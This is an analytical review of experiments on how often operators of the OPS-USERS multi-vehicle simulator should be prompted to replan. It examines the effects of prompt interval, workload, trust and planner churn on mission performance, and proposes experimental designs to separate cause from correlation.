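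The same doubt applies to the comparisons by experience. The 16 people from earlier experiments covered slightly more area (p = 0.052), were slightly busier (p = 0.061) and ended with longer prompt intervals (p = 0.061) than the 13 who had just trained. None of these differences was significant at the usual 0.05 level, and if the researchers counted each person's three missions separately, the p-values are probably too low. The meaning of "experience" is also unclear, because both groups had the same total training time. The first group had trained at least a month earlier and had chosen to come back for another experiment.

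The researchers tested 11 measures against both starting interval and experience, for 22 tests in all. About one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance even if neither factor had any effect. The three differences in mission results are far too strong to dismiss as chance, but the effect of starting interval on final intervals (p = 0.041) could be a chance result. This is another reason to be cautious about how far the starting interval influenced people who used the dial.

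### Which scenario went with which starting interval?

Another weakness in the design could explain more of the puzzle. Each person flew three scenarios, which Clare and colleagues describe as "different, but similar in difficulty". They don't explain how they judged the difficulty or how they paired the scenarios with the starting intervals.

If every scenario appeared equally often with every starting interval, differences in difficulty between scenarios would cancel out. But if the 45-second start always came with the same scenario, anything that made hostile targets easier to destroy in that scenario would look like a benefit of 45-second prompts. Balancing the order of the intervals would not fix this, because each scenario would move with its interval. Clare and colleagues sometimes write as though each interval had its own scenario, as in "the 120 second interval scenario", but this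 might just be loose wording.

Several results look like what fixed pairs would produce. The three measures that differed all depend on the targets, including where they start and which way they move. Area covered, which didn't differ, depends on the targets least, because the vehicles can sweep much the same ground wherever the targets are. Fixed pairs would also explain how scores could differ without a change in how often people replanned, and why the number of hostile targets destroyed was highest at the middle interval. A direct effect of prompting would more naturally produce a steady rise or fall from 30 to 120 seconds, although an optimum in the middle is possible.

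The fixed-interval experiment is some counterevidence, because frequent prompts went with worse performance there too. The poor results at the 30-second start are therefore not an isolated finding. That support would be much weaker if both experiments paired scenarios with intervals in the same way. A table of scores by scenario and starting interval, made from the original data, should easily show whether each scenario appeared at all three intervals.

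In his doctoral thesis, Clare describes another OPS-USERS experiment, which compared prompt intervals of 30 and 45 seconds without giving operators a dial to change them. Thirty-one operators each flew two ten-minute missions, one at each interval, in a balanced order. The missions were busy, with 20 targets and vehicles that flew five times as fast as in the objective-function experiment. Operators had a higher workload at 30 seconds, but performance did not differ significantly.

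This makes it harder to recommend 45 seconds as the best interval. If just starting at 45 instead of 30 improves a mission, keeping the interval at 45 throughout should help at least as much. However, the two experiments may not conflict. Clare discusses this result while testing a computer model that measures performance by area covered and leaves out the destruction of hostile targets. Area covered did not differ in the dial experiment either. The thesis result may have no bearing on the number of hostile targets destroyed, the only measure on which 45 seconds did better than both alternatives.

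### More targets destroyed, but worse tracking

Maere and colleagues also say in their abstract that more replanning "caused" a rise in the number of targets destroyed but made tracking worse. The 2012 paper does not report this relationship.

The trade-off in the abstract concerns how much operators replanned, which was only modestly related to how often the system prompted them. It is therefore compatible with the later finding that prompt intervals did not correlate with any mission measure. The 2012 paper does not report a test of actual replans against mission scores, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the trade-off.

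The trade-off doesn't explain the differences between starting intervals, though. Tracking was worst when the interval started at 30 seconds. More frequent replanning could explain that, but operators should then also have destroyed the most targets. They didn't, and their average replan interval was not detectably shorter than with the other starting intervals.

If the trade-off is real, the value of frequent replanning depends on how much weight a commander gives each measure. Maere and colleagues leave the effect on "net mission performance" to further research.

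The experiment could not justify the word "caused", because the operators decided when to replan. An operator who finds several hostile targets has more reasons to open the Schedule Comparison Tool, since the vehicles can't attack until a strike is on the approved list. Missions with many destroyed targets would then contain many replans, even if the extra replans did not increase the number destroyed. Poor tracking could also lead to replanning, since an operator who has lost a target may go back to the schedule to assign a vehicle to search for it.

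## Does frequent replanning lower the score, or is it a sign of trouble?

In the experiments with fixed intervals and with the dial, operators chose when to replan. So if missions with many replans score lower, replanning may have lowered the scores, or operators may have replanned more because the missions were already going badly. For example, an operator who has just lost two targets has a good reason to open the Schedule Comparison Tool, but the mission will probably score badly whether or not the operator opens it.

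The trouble can come from the mission, the plan or the operator's opinion of the planner. Several targets may be lost at once, so the operator reschedules repeatedly while the tracking score falls. Or the current plan may be poor. In the objective-function experiment, which had no set prompt interval, a poor plan would also have produced more prompts, because a better schedule would have been easy to find. An operator who distrusts the planner may check its schedules constantly and also reject good ones.

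An invented example shows how a correlation between replanning and score can mislead. In each of five missions, the targets stay close together, the operator replans 10 times, and the team finds 80% of the targets. In each of five others, the targets scatter, the operator replans 20 times, and the team finds 60%. Across the ten missions, 10 extra replans are associated with a drop of 20 percentage points, even if no replan did any harm.

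The opposite error is also possible. A quick operator finishes identifying targets early, which leaves time to replan, and the same quickness raises the operator's score. If frequent replanning does some harm, that operator's good scores will hide it.

### What each comparison can establish

Comparing missions with different assigned prompt intervals avoids most of this, because the experimenters choose the interval before anything has gone wrong. Such a comparison establishes the effect of prompting, including any effect on operators who ignore the prompts. Getting from there to the effect of a replan takes another step:

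effect of one replan = (score at short interval − score at long interval) / (replans at short interval − replans at long interval).

If a short interval between prompts leads to 3 more replans and lowers the share of targets found by 6 percentage points, each extra replan lowers that share by 2 points. This calculation assumes that prompts affect the score only by making people replan. If prompts also distract people who don't respond to them, the calculation wrongly attributes the effect of that distraction to replanning.

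The calculation also needs a clear difference in the number of replans. In the dial experiment, Clare and colleagues found lower scores at the shortest starting interval, but no detectable difference in how often people replanned. Dividing the difference in scores by a difference in replans close to zero would give a huge and meaningless figure.

Comparisons based on how often operators chose to replan rule out fewer alternative explanations. Comparing two missions by the same person removes differences in skill, but one mission may still have been harder. Comparing different minutes of one mission removes both problems, but missions change as they go on. In the objective-function experiment, Clare found that operators tried to force a task into about 17% of the proposed schedules at the start, and into about a third of them after the first five minutes. Other kinds of intervention also tended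 to increase. Meanwhile, the vehicles covered less and less new ground because less remained. They could therefore cover little new ground in minutes with many replans, even if every replan helped.

### More replans without a lower score

The experiment that compared 30- and 45-second prompts without a dial comes closest to testing the effect of replanning itself. Performance in its busy ten-minute missions did not differ significantly between the two intervals. Clare also reports that the shorter interval led to more replanning, an effect that was not detected in the dial experiment.

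Clare fitted a constant replan rate to each set of missions and gives the typical error both in replans and as a percentage. Dividing the error in replans by the percentage error gives a rough estimate of five replans every two minutes at the 30-second prompting interval and four at the 45-second interval. The system prompted operators about 4 and 2.7 times, respectively, in the same two minutes. Operators therefore replanned more often than they were prompted to at both settings, and shortening the interval from 45 to 30 seconds raised the number of prompts by half but the number of replans by only about a quarter.

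Trouble in the mission probably did not cause the extra replans, because the researchers produced them by changing the interval. If each one did serious harm, the 30-second missions should have scored lower. However, five extra replans in ten minutes is a small increase. Clare's comparison also relies on area covered, so the team could still have lost some tracking time or a hostile target because of the extra replans.

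Clare's own explanation is that the extra interventions helped somewhat, but the extra workload canceled out the benefit. If that is right, replanning would have two opposing effects, and an average close to zero would hide both.

### The best searchers replanned more often

The clearest evidence against treating frequent replanning as a sign of trouble comes from the 20-minute missions of the objective-function experiment. Clare clustered all 60 missions by the area the vehicles had covered by the end. Eleven missions formed a high-scoring group that covered 76.6% of the area on average, and 26 formed a low-scoring group that covered 53.2%. He left the 23 missions in between out of the comparison.

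Operators in the high-scoring missions replanned significantly more often (p = 0.003). They also spent less time evaluating new schedules (p = 0.022) and created more search tasks (p < 0.001), without being significantly busier overall.

By the same rough method as before, operators replanned an estimated three or four times every two minutes in the high-scoring missions and two or three times in the low-scoring ones. Both rates are at or below those in the busy ten-minute missions. Scores may improve as operators go from replanning rarely to replanning fairly often, then level off or fall if they replan even more. The two experiments can't establish this pattern, though, because the busy missions had faster vehicles and more targets.

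At least two things other than replanning could explain the high scores. First, operators who can judge a schedule quickly have more time for everything else. Second, operators who create many search tasks have to replan often to get them to the vehicles. Operators in the high-scoring missions made the fewest replans per search task. The vehicles may have covered more ground because of where these operators sent them, and an operator who replanned just as often without adding tasks might have gained nothing.

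The result also depends on the measure. When Clare grouped the missions by targets found, he found no significant differences between what operators did in the best and worst missions. He then concentrated on area covered, partly because the differences appeared there and partly because it is a continuous measure that operators can see on the map. Choosing a measure after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely, although chance would still rarely produce a p-value below 0.001. The 37 missions in the comparison came from at most 30 people, so at least seven people appear twice.

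After each mission, operators rated their satisfaction with the planner's schedules from 1 to 5, and those in the high-scoring missions gave significantly lower ratings (p = 0.007). Across all the missions, less satisfied operators created more search tasks (a correlation of −0.394). Clare treats satisfaction as a stand-in for trust and suggests that the better operators noticed sooner that the planner searches imperfectly, and corrected for it. But because operators gave the ratings after the mission, spending 20 minutes correcting schedules may itself have lowered their satisfaction.

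This is consistent with the fixed-interval experiment, in which operators who followed the prompts scored better, since they could follow the prompts without liking the schedules.

Clare found a similar pattern in data from a different simulator. In a search-and-rescue experiment by Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli, pairs of operators supervised 24 robots looking for 34 victims inside a building. The robots searched by themselves, but an operator could take manual control of one at a time. Teams found significantly fewer victims in the trials with the least manual control, and they did no better in the trials with the most than in those with a moderate amount. As in OPS-USERS, the operators chose how much to intervene. They also took control for longer in later trials, when they knew the layout of the building, so practice could account for part of the difference.

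### What an operator adds to the planner

Comparing ordinary operators with one who never changes the planner's choices gives better evidence that intervention helps. Clare ran an OPS-USERS mission with an "obedient" operator, who accepted every schedule the planner proposed and never edited one or created a search task. This operator still identified targets, answered messages and approved weapons fire. The vehicles covered 56.2% of the area.

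| Missions | Area covered | Compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obedient operator | 56.2% | – |
| Objective-function experiment, low-scoring group | 53.2% | 5% less |
| Objective-function experiment, all missions | 61.7% | 10% more |
| Objective-function experiment, high-scoring group | 76.6% | 36% more |

The average operator therefore improved the search, while the low-scoring group did slightly worse than no guidance. That shortfall was only 3 percentage points and could easily be luck, because the baseline is a single obedient mission. In a later experiment with missions of the same length, 80 of 96 missions covered more than the obedient operator's 56.2%, with a best of 85.0%, and the other 16 covered less. Clare designed his computer model of the operator so that human input could lower performance as well as raise it.

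Cummings and colleagues report a larger benefit. In their experiment, people who guided the planner improved the system's performance by up to 50%, though that was the largest gain, not a typical one. Human help did not significantly improve tasks that needed precise, rapid calculation. This fits how OPS-USERS divides the work. A person is unlikely to time return visits to targets better than the planner does, but can see that no vehicle has visited a far corner of the map.

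Their experiment used the fixed prompt intervals, so the same set-up produced evidence that human guidance helps and that very frequent prompting hurts. These findings are compatible. An obedient operator who answers every prompt may open the Schedule Comparison Tool as often as anyone else yet add nothing to the planner's schedules. Comparing people with such an operator measures the value of the search tasks and corrections people add, and gives no reason to think that replanning more often is better.

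### When the controls create the need to intervene

How often people intervene also depends on their controls. In Clare and colleagues' objective-function experiment, operators who could combine several goals in the planner's formula changed it less often than those who could choose only one at a time. Those who could combine goals also had a better grasp of the situation and more spare mental capacity.

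Operators with a single-goal control probably make more changes because they want the vehicles both to search and to track, so they have to keep switching between the two. The extra changes then reflect a limit of the control, regardless of how the mission is going. Some replanning may likewise happen because the planner's formula leaves out something the operator cares about, so the operator has to correct one schedule after another.

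Because the researchers assigned the type of control, this is experimental evidence that a system can reduce one kind of intervention without a detectable loss of performance. That intervention was changing the formula, however, and a designer could not assume that the same holds for replans.

New orders from above are another ordinary reason for an operator to revise the schedule. In his master's thesis on the experiment, Clare reports that operators performed better in missions where their orders changed every five minutes than in those with constant orders. A count of replans would not distinguish an operator carrying out new orders from one recovering from a mistake.

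Outdoor flights add problems that the simulated missions leave out. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) analyzes two experiments with human operators and uses flight tests to examine the effects of vehicle failures and an uncertain environment. *Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) describes closely related tests, in which three quadrotors and a fixed-wing aircraft supported an uncrewed cargo aircraft on a resupply mission. The operator entered and modified tasks, and the aircraft divided them up with the same auction method as in OPS-USERS.

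Thirteen of the 14 trials met their objectives, so success varied too little to show whether replanning affected it. The researchers did see the planner repeatedly change its assignments and paths, and they link this to the uncertainties of flying outdoors. If the conditions that led to replanning also made missions harder to complete, replanning and failure would tend to occur together even if replanning did no harm.

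### What happened when researchers changed operators' trust

Experimenters can influence an operator's trust in the planner more easily than they can make a plan go wrong at a natural moment. Clare tried to influence trust in a study of 48 people, who each flew two 20-minute missions. Before the missions, one group read praise of the planner by earlier users, another read complaints about it, and a third read nothing.

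Clare's computer model is based on the assumptions that people with less trust intervene more, and that intervening more improves the search until the operator is overloaded. He used it to predict that operators who had read the complaints would cover 12% more area than those who had read the praise.

In the objective-function experiment, the model had accounted for more than 97% of the variation in area covered over time, but at most about 4% of the variation in how often people replanned. With human guidance set to zero, it also matched the obedient operator's mission almost perfectly. Area covered rises quickly at first and then levels off in nearly any mission, so a model can reproduce that curve without correctly describing how operators behave.

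The three groups did not differ significantly in area covered or in any other mission measure except wrongly destroyed targets. In 14 missions, an operator destroyed a target against orders or destroyed a friendly one, and 11 of those missions were in the group that had read complaints. That group had a third of the operators, so an even spread would have given it four or five. Clare thinks these operators probably had less attention to spare and missed or misunderstood an order.

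The mistakes suggest that a poor opinion of the planner can lower performance independently of replanning. If a poor opinion also leads people to replan more, missions with many replans will contain more mistakes, even though the replans did not cause them. However, reading the complaints did not significantly lower people's reported trust compared with reading nothing, so it is unclear whether distrust caused the mistakes.

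Among frequent gamers, the predicted difference did appear. *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* and Clare's thesis both report that gamers primed for lower trust had a 10% advantage over those primed for higher trust. Because Clare chose which gamers read which priming text, this difference is better evidence of cause than a comparison of gamers who already differed in trust would be.

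But none of his five hypotheses was about gamers, and a difference that appears in one subgroup but not in the whole sample needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Even if it is replicated, it doesn't isolate the effect of replanning. Operators in these missions typically replan once or twice a minute. Gamers with less trust could have covered more ground by replanning more often than that, by creating more search tasks while replanning at the same rate, or by editing schedules that others would have accepted unchanged.

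### An experiment that would separate cause from sign

To measure how replanning affects the score, researchers would have to set the replanning schedule instead of leaving it to operators. They could disable the replan button and have the Schedule Comparison Tool open automatically every 30, 60 or 120 seconds, with the operator free to accept, edit or cancel. Each operator would fly at all three rates, and each scenario would appear equally often at each rate. The analysis should include operators who cancel immediately, because excluding them would let operators' choices affect the comparison again.

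Assigning the rate does not solve everything. A team that replans every 30 seconds works from fresher plans than one that replans every 120 seconds, so a difference in scores would combine the benefit of newer information with the cost of reviewing it. The researchers therefore need to hold the quality of the plans fixed while they vary how often the operator reviews them. They can do this by separating the review from the change of plan:

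| | Vehicles keep their current plan | Vehicles receive a new plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator reviews a schedule** | The tool opens, but its proposal is the same as the current plan | The tool opens with a new plan, and the operator can only confirm it |
| **Operator does not review** | Nothing happens | The system installs the new plan without asking |

The same planner would produce the new plans at the same set times in both cells of the right-hand column. If missions score lower when the tool opens with an unchanged plan than when nothing happens, reviewing the plan lowers the score. If they score lower when the system installs new plans without being asked than when the vehicles keep their old ones, changing the plan lowers the score. An ordinary replan can involve both a review and a change of plan.

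This design has its own weaknesses. Operators would soon notice that some proposals change nothing, and might start to dismiss all of them without looking. Making these empty reviews a small share of the total would help, but the experiment would then need more missions. Installing plans without approval also departs from how OPS-USERS works, so the researchers would have to leave weapons fire under the operator's control. An operator who can only confirm a plan has less to do than one who can edit it, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much an ordinary review hurts performance.

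The software should also record the state of the mission just before each replan, including how many detections are waiting for a label, how many messages are unanswered, how uncertain the positions of the tracked targets are, and how much better the planner rates its new schedule than the old one. In an experiment with assigned replans, these records would show whether a replan does more harm at a busy moment than at a quiet one.

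If the recordings of earlier experiments contain enough of this detail, researchers could first try a version that needs no new experiment. They would match each replan with a moment when the mission was in a similar state but the operator did not replan, and compare what happened in the next minute or two. This would remove much of the effect of hard moments and poor plans, but not the effect of reasons known only to the operator, such as a suspicion that a boat is about to leave its expected course.

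In a new experiment, researchers could also account for those reasons by randomizing whether the tool opens every 30 seconds. A ten-minute mission would include 20 of these random decisions, so 30 operators flying three missions each would provide 1,800. The operators' suspicions would be equally common before decisions to open the tool and decisions to leave it closed. However, the effects of a replan can last much longer than 30 seconds, especially when it sends a vehicle across the map, so the researchers would still need to compare whole missions flown at different replanning rates.

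## Can operator workload explain the lower scores?

One explanation for the lower scores at short prompt intervals is that operators had too much to do. If a prompt arrives while the operator is labeling a target, for example, the operator leaves that task, opens the Schedule Comparison Tool and spends several seconds comparing schedules. Meanwhile, detections, chat messages and requests to fire pile up, because the operator can handle only one at a time. Some of these delays hurt mission performance, as when a hostile target moves away before the operator labels it or an armed aircraft circles while it waits for permission to fire.

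A short interval lowers the score in this way only if the prompts delay the operator's other tasks and those delays do harm. The operator may ignore the prompt, glance at the schedule for two seconds, or have nothing else waiting. Some delays are also harmless, since a friendly target can usually wait for its label.

### How reviews use up the operator's time

In an invented example, the operator reviews a schedule at every prompt, each review takes 12 seconds, and all other tasks together take 45% of the mission time.

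| Prompt interval | Time on reviews | Time on other tasks | Total busy time | Free time per interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 40% | 45% | 85% | 4.5 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 27% | 45% | 72% | about 13 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 10% | 45% | 55% | 54 seconds |

At the 30-second interval, the operator has only 4.5 free seconds between prompts and needs them to watch four vehicles. An unexpected 15-second task uses the free time of more than three of these intervals, whereas at 120 seconds it fits easily into the free time of one.

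Waiting also grows faster than busy time. In a simple queueing model, tasks arrive at random and vary widely in length, and one person handles them in order of arrival. The average wait before the operator starts a task is then

average wait = average task length × utilization / (1 − utilization).

If tasks take 12 seconds on average, the wait is about 15 seconds at 55% utilization, 30 seconds at 72% and 68 seconds at 85%. Shortening the interval from 120 to 30 seconds therefore raises utilization by about half but more than quadruples the wait. Real waits would probably be shorter, because prompts arrive at fairly regular intervals and operators can deal with urgent tasks first. If a review took 5 seconds instead of 12, utilization at the 30-second interval would be 62% rather than 85%.

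The Schedule Comparison Tool replaced the map in the fixed-interval experiment. If it does the same in the example, the operator also cannot see the vehicles for 40% of the mission at the 30-second interval, and could miss something important even when no other task is waiting.

The consenters in that experiment followed the prompts and still had a lower workload than the other operators, which doesn't fit this account well. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to how overloaded an operator is.

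### Do vehicles wait longer when the operator is busier?

The best evidence on this link comes from a different simulator. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, ran an experiment with 74 participants and found that high utilization was associated with longer waits caused by operators' inattention. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment. In ten-minute missions, participants chose destinations for air and underwater vehicles, identified objects in images and steered the vehicles around threat areas that appeared without warning.

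Nehme measured waiting as the time from when a new threat area crossed a vehicle's path to when the operator responded. Avoiding threats was the participants' highest priority, so a slow response probably meant they hadn't noticed the threat. A delay in identifying an object would have been harder to interpret, because an operator might have put the task off deliberately. Nehme divided each mission into four windows of 2.5 minutes and compared response times across utilization bands 10 percentage points wide.

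The experiment included three types of team that differed in how varied their vehicles were. In all three, operators responded more slowly at 80–90% utilization than at 60–70%. Scores were also lower at 80–90% than at 40–50%, 60–70% or 70–80%, and lower at 70–80% than at 60–70%. This fits the earlier finding that performance can drop once utilization exceeds 70%. In the invented example, an operator at the 30-second interval would be in the 80–90% band, where responses were slower and scores were lower.

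To predict such effects, Nehme built a computer model that treats the operator as a server with a queue. After the operator finishes a task for a vehicle, that vehicle can run for a time *z* before it needs attention again. The model adds a delay *y*, which depends on utilization *ρ*, before the operator notices:

time until the task reaches the operator = *z* + *y*(*ρ*).

Nehme assumed that *y* is U-shaped, with long delays when the operator is either very busy or nearly idle. This shape came from the Yerkes-Dodson law, an older theory about arousal and performance. The measured response times support the rise at high utilization, but the results at low utilization conflict between two types of team. Operators in one type responded more slowly at 30–40% utilization than at 40–70%, while those in the other responded faster at 30–40% than at 60–70%.

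Nehme tested the model on data from an older experiment with two to eight ground robots, and it fitted better with the delay than without. This is weak evidence, because Nehme chose the height of the curve to fit those data and a height of zero would have removed the delay, so including it could not have made the fit worse. Donmez and colleagues have stronger evidence, because using the relation they had measured also improved their model's predictions for other types of team.

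These results don't show that reviewing schedules overloads people. The researchers did not control how busy operators were, so several threats appearing at once could have both kept an operator busy and lowered the score. Replanning was also quick in this simulator. Changing a vehicle's destination took about 3 seconds, while identifying an object in an image took about 25, so identifying objects probably accounted for most of the workload.

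### Four aircraft at two tempos

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, controlled how often operators had to replan. Each operator supervised four simulated aircraft ordered to destroy 19 targets, each within a set time window. Twelve people, nine with a military background, each flew two 30-minute missions. The slower mission had 7 events that required replanning, and the faster one had 13. An event could be a new target or threat area, a change of orders, or a breakdown that forced an aircraft to return to base.

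In the faster mission, scores were lower (p = 0.001), operators rated their workload higher (p < 0.001), and they took longer to answer chat messages (p = 0.003). Operators' own habits can't explain the difference, because the experimenters set the number of events. But the events also made the mission itself harder. An operator who ignores a new threat area may lose points at once, while an OPS-USERS operator who ignores a prompt still has a workable plan. The experiment shows that more forced changes lower performance, but it doesn't show that more prompts would.

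Thirteen events in 30 minutes is one every 138 seconds on average, which is less frequent than the prompts at the longest interval in the fixed-interval experiment. Their timing probably mattered more than their number. In the slower mission, single events came about three minutes apart, and operators had time to recover. In the faster one, two or three events sometimes came within a minute, and Mitchell and colleagues saw operators become overwhelmed only in that mission. One operator got confused about an aircraft's route and left it circling for over seven minutes, so it missed its three remaining targets. Another tried to keep up with all four aircraft and managed them all badly until giving up on one.

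Mitchell and colleagues also recorded why aircraft were waiting. On average, at least one aircraft was waiting for about 19% of the mission.

| Why the aircraft was waiting | Share of waiting, slower mission | Share of waiting, faster mission | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator had not noticed that it needed attention | 63% | 72% | −0.89 |
| The operator was busy with another aircraft | 5% | 11% | −0.59 |
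| The operator was already working on it | 32% | 17% | −0.26 |

Queues are central to the overload account, but they made up only a small part of the waiting. Most of it came from operators not noticing that an aircraft needed them. Overload can also cause operators to miss this, and this kind of waiting increased in the faster mission. The calculation in the invented example uses a formula for queues, which leaves this waiting out, so it covers only part of the possible harm. The correlation of −0.89 overstates how much waiting lowered the score, because a missed target counted as 30 seconds of waiting and earned no points.

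The experiment compared four levels of decision support, with three people at each:

- **Manual:** a table listed each aircraft's targets and deadlines.
- **Passive:** a colored timeline showed the same information.
- **Active:** the timeline also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended delaying particular targets.
- **Super active:** the software armed and fired the weapons itself, with up to 30 seconds' warning in which the operator could stop it.

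The super active level had the best scores, and in the faster mission it did significantly better than the active level (p = 0.032). At this level, though, operators sometimes failed to stop the software from destroying a target that new orders had removed from the list. These mistakes were more common at the manual and super active levels than at the other two, but there were only eight in the whole experiment, seven of them in the faster missions, and the difference between levels was not significant. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the passive level probably offered the best balance of benefits and drawbacks.

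Operators at the active level did worst, although that level was meant to reduce their workload. They saw busy periods far ahead and tried to improve the schedules of all four aircraft at once. They tended to request more delays than other operators, and often kept asking for a delay until they got it while other aircraft waited. This matches the overload account quite closely, since software that showed possible improvements led people to spend too much time on the schedule. But only three people worked at this level, so one or two poor planners could have produced much of the effect.

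### Lower scores without higher utilization

The results of the dial experiment are harder to explain by overload, because operators found and tracked targets less well when the dial started at 30 seconds but were not detectably busier.

A small rise in workload could have gone undetected, and it could matter if operators were already close to their limit. By the queueing formula, going from 50% to 55% utilization lengthens the average wait by about a fifth, while going from 85% to 90% lengthens it by more than half. However, operators rated their own workload as middling, which doesn't suggest that they were close to their limit.

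The experiment that compared fixed prompts at 30 and 45 seconds had the opposite result, with a higher workload at 30 seconds but no detectable fall in scores. Workload and scores changed together only in the original fixed-interval experiment. Average workload may be one cause of the lower scores, but it's unlikely to be the only one.

Reviews could also lower scores without raising utilization, if operators make time for them by doing less of their other work. In a hypothetical example, an operator is busy for 60% of the mission at both the 120-second and 30-second intervals. Reviews take 10% of the mission at 120 seconds and 40% at 30 seconds, so the share left for labeling targets, creating search tasks and answering messages falls from 50% to 20%.

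Some evidence suggests that people adjust their work in this way. In Nehme's experiment, operators averaged 27.6 seconds to identify an object in missions with 53.7% utilization, and 24.4 seconds in missions with 63.9%. Nehme suggests that they felt able to take longer when the pace was slower. In Hart's four-hour missions, operators with different prompt intervals also drifted toward a similar level of utilization.

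But reviews can leave less time for other work only if they take more time in total. Operators in the dial experiment replanned about as often at all three starting intervals, so each review would have had to take longer when the dial started at 30 seconds. Breaking utilization down by type of task would show whether this happened.

### What utilization misses

Utilization includes the time an operator spends on a review, but it can leave out the time needed to return to the previous task. Suppose an operator needs 4 seconds after each review to find the right place on the map again. In a ten-minute mission, twenty reviews would add 80 seconds, or 13% of the mission, while five would add 20 seconds, or about 3%. Utilization would not include this extra time, because looking at the map doesn't count as busy time.

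Switching time and decision time are difficult to measure. Mitchell and colleagues did not record switching times separately but recommended that later work study them. Nehme could not always tell how long operators had spent choosing a new destination, because they sometimes dealt with something else before entering it. Nehme's utilization figures therefore leave out this thinking time.

Average utilization also hides short periods of overload. An operator who is busy for 95% of the first 3 minutes and 45% of the next 12 averages only 55%. In the dial experiment, operators who started at 30 seconds may have been overloaded for a few minutes before they changed the setting or began to ignore the prompts. Calculating utilization in 2.5-minute windows, as Nehme did, would help show whether this happened.

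The effect of a delay also depends on the importance of the waiting task. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) warn that failing to attend to high-priority tasks in time can make the whole system less effective and might even be catastrophic. A review that delays another task by 12 seconds adds the same amount to utilization whether that task is a status report or a weapon launch, but delaying the launch is much more likely to affect the score.

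Eye tracking could detect some of what utilization misses. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, asked pilots mid-mission where their uncrewed vehicles were and timed their gaze responses to study how additional drones affect situational awareness. In OPS-USERS, researchers could ask the same kind of question just before and just after a review. If operators took longer to look at the right vehicle afterward, the review would have slowed them even after they left the tool.

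Any single measure of awareness needs checking against others, though. Mitchell and colleagues measured operators' awareness with questions in the chat window and with an expert observer's ratings. The two measures disagreed, so the researchers dropped the answers and kept the ratings. The ratings partly depended on missed targets and unnecessary waiting, so it is less surprising that they were lower in the mission with lower scores.

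### Too little to do

Long prompt intervals could also do harm, because an operator with little to do may get bored, look away and notice problems late. This is why Nehme's assumed curve also rises at low utilization. If short intervals overload operators and long ones bore them, an interval in between should work best. This might explain why operators in the dial experiment destroyed the most hostile targets when the dial started at 45 seconds.

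However, the short OPS-USERS missions probably weren't quiet enough to test this. Operators seldom waited a full 120 seconds before replanning, perhaps because they were bored or reasonably believed that a better plan was available, so the missions provide little evidence about operators who sit idle for two minutes.

Hart's four-hour missions, with prompts at least 10 minutes apart, are a better test. Operators were distracted most of the time, and they spent less time focused on the mission each hour. Even so, Hart found that low workload did not necessarily lower performance. Some operators did better than participants in a moderate-workload study, and others did worse. The top performers either stayed extremely focused or switched their attention in ways that kept them engaged.

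Hart's results also show that attention and utilization can relate to performance differently. Operators who spent more time focused on the mission performed better, especially at tracking. Operators with higher utilization did better at searching and at destroying hostile targets, but the automation tracked targets less well in their missions. These are associations, because Hart assigned prompt intervals, not attention or utilization, but they are still a reason not to use utilization as a substitute for attention.

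The pattern for utilization resembles the trade-off Maere and colleagues reported, in which more replanning went with more destroyed targets but worse tracking. Overload probably did not cause the poor tracking in missions as quiet as Hart's. Perhaps the busier operators kept assigning new tasks that took the vehicles away from the return visits the planner had scheduled. If so, the changes to the plan harmed tracking, and an operator with plenty of free time could cause just as much harm by making them.

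## Can changing the plan too often waste the vehicles' work?

Changing the plan can do harm even if reviewing the change takes no time, because the vehicles have usually started carrying out the old plan. An aircraft that turns back halfway to a target has wasted the trip. Churn is repeated reassignment that wastes travel or preparation.

In an invented example, an aircraft flies at 20 meters per second and can do either of two equally valuable tasks, A and B, which lie 2 kilometers away in opposite directions. Random errors in the planner's estimates of the tasks' values reverse its choice at every replan. If the system replans every 30 seconds, the aircraft flies 600 meters toward A, flies back to where it started, and repeats this without ever reaching either task. The same thing happens at 45 seconds, except that the aircraft turns back after 900 meters. At 120 seconds, the aircraft reaches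 A after 100 seconds, before the next replan.

A reversal at every replan would be very unlikely. If each replan picks A or B at random, the aircraft eventually reaches one of them.

| Time between replans | Arrival if every replan reverses the choice | Average arrival if every replan picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | never | 460 seconds |
| 45 seconds | never | 370 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 seconds |

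Even with random choices, a 100-second trip takes most of a ten-minute mission when replanning happens every 30 seconds. Lengthening the interval from 30 to 45 seconds helps much less than lengthening it from 45 to 120, because at 120 seconds the aircraft can finish the trip between replans.

### Why a planner reverses its choice

Southern (2010) explains in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* that the best few plans may differ very little in score, so successive replans can give inconsistent results when the information is noisy. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*, trace the noise to errors about where a target is, how it is moving and what it is. A planner that reacts immediately to every observation follows these errors, and in the extreme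 case the assignments never stop changing.

Distance usually gives some protection. In one scoring rule that Bertuccelli and colleagues describe, a task loses value the longer a vehicle needs to reach it:

score of a task = value × λ^(arrival time),

where λ is a number slightly below 1. In the example, an aircraft that has flown toward A for 30 seconds is 70 seconds from A and 130 seconds from B. If λ is 0.999 per second, B has to look about 6% more valuable than A before the planner turns the aircraft around. If λ is 0.99, B has to look 83% more valuable. The protection also grows with the distance flown, since after 45 seconds the 6% becomes 9%. Churn is therefore most likely when the planner puts little weight on arrival time, or when the errors are large.

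The auction that OPS-USERS vehicles use to divide tasks can turn a small change into a larger one. A vehicle's bid for each task depends on the tasks already on its list. If another vehicle outbids it for one of them, it has to give up that task and every task it added later, because its bids for the later tasks are no longer correct. For example, a vehicle that loses the second of its five tasks also puts the last three back up for auction. Bertuccelli and colleagues warn that assignments from the original version of this method can be extremely sensitive to noise.

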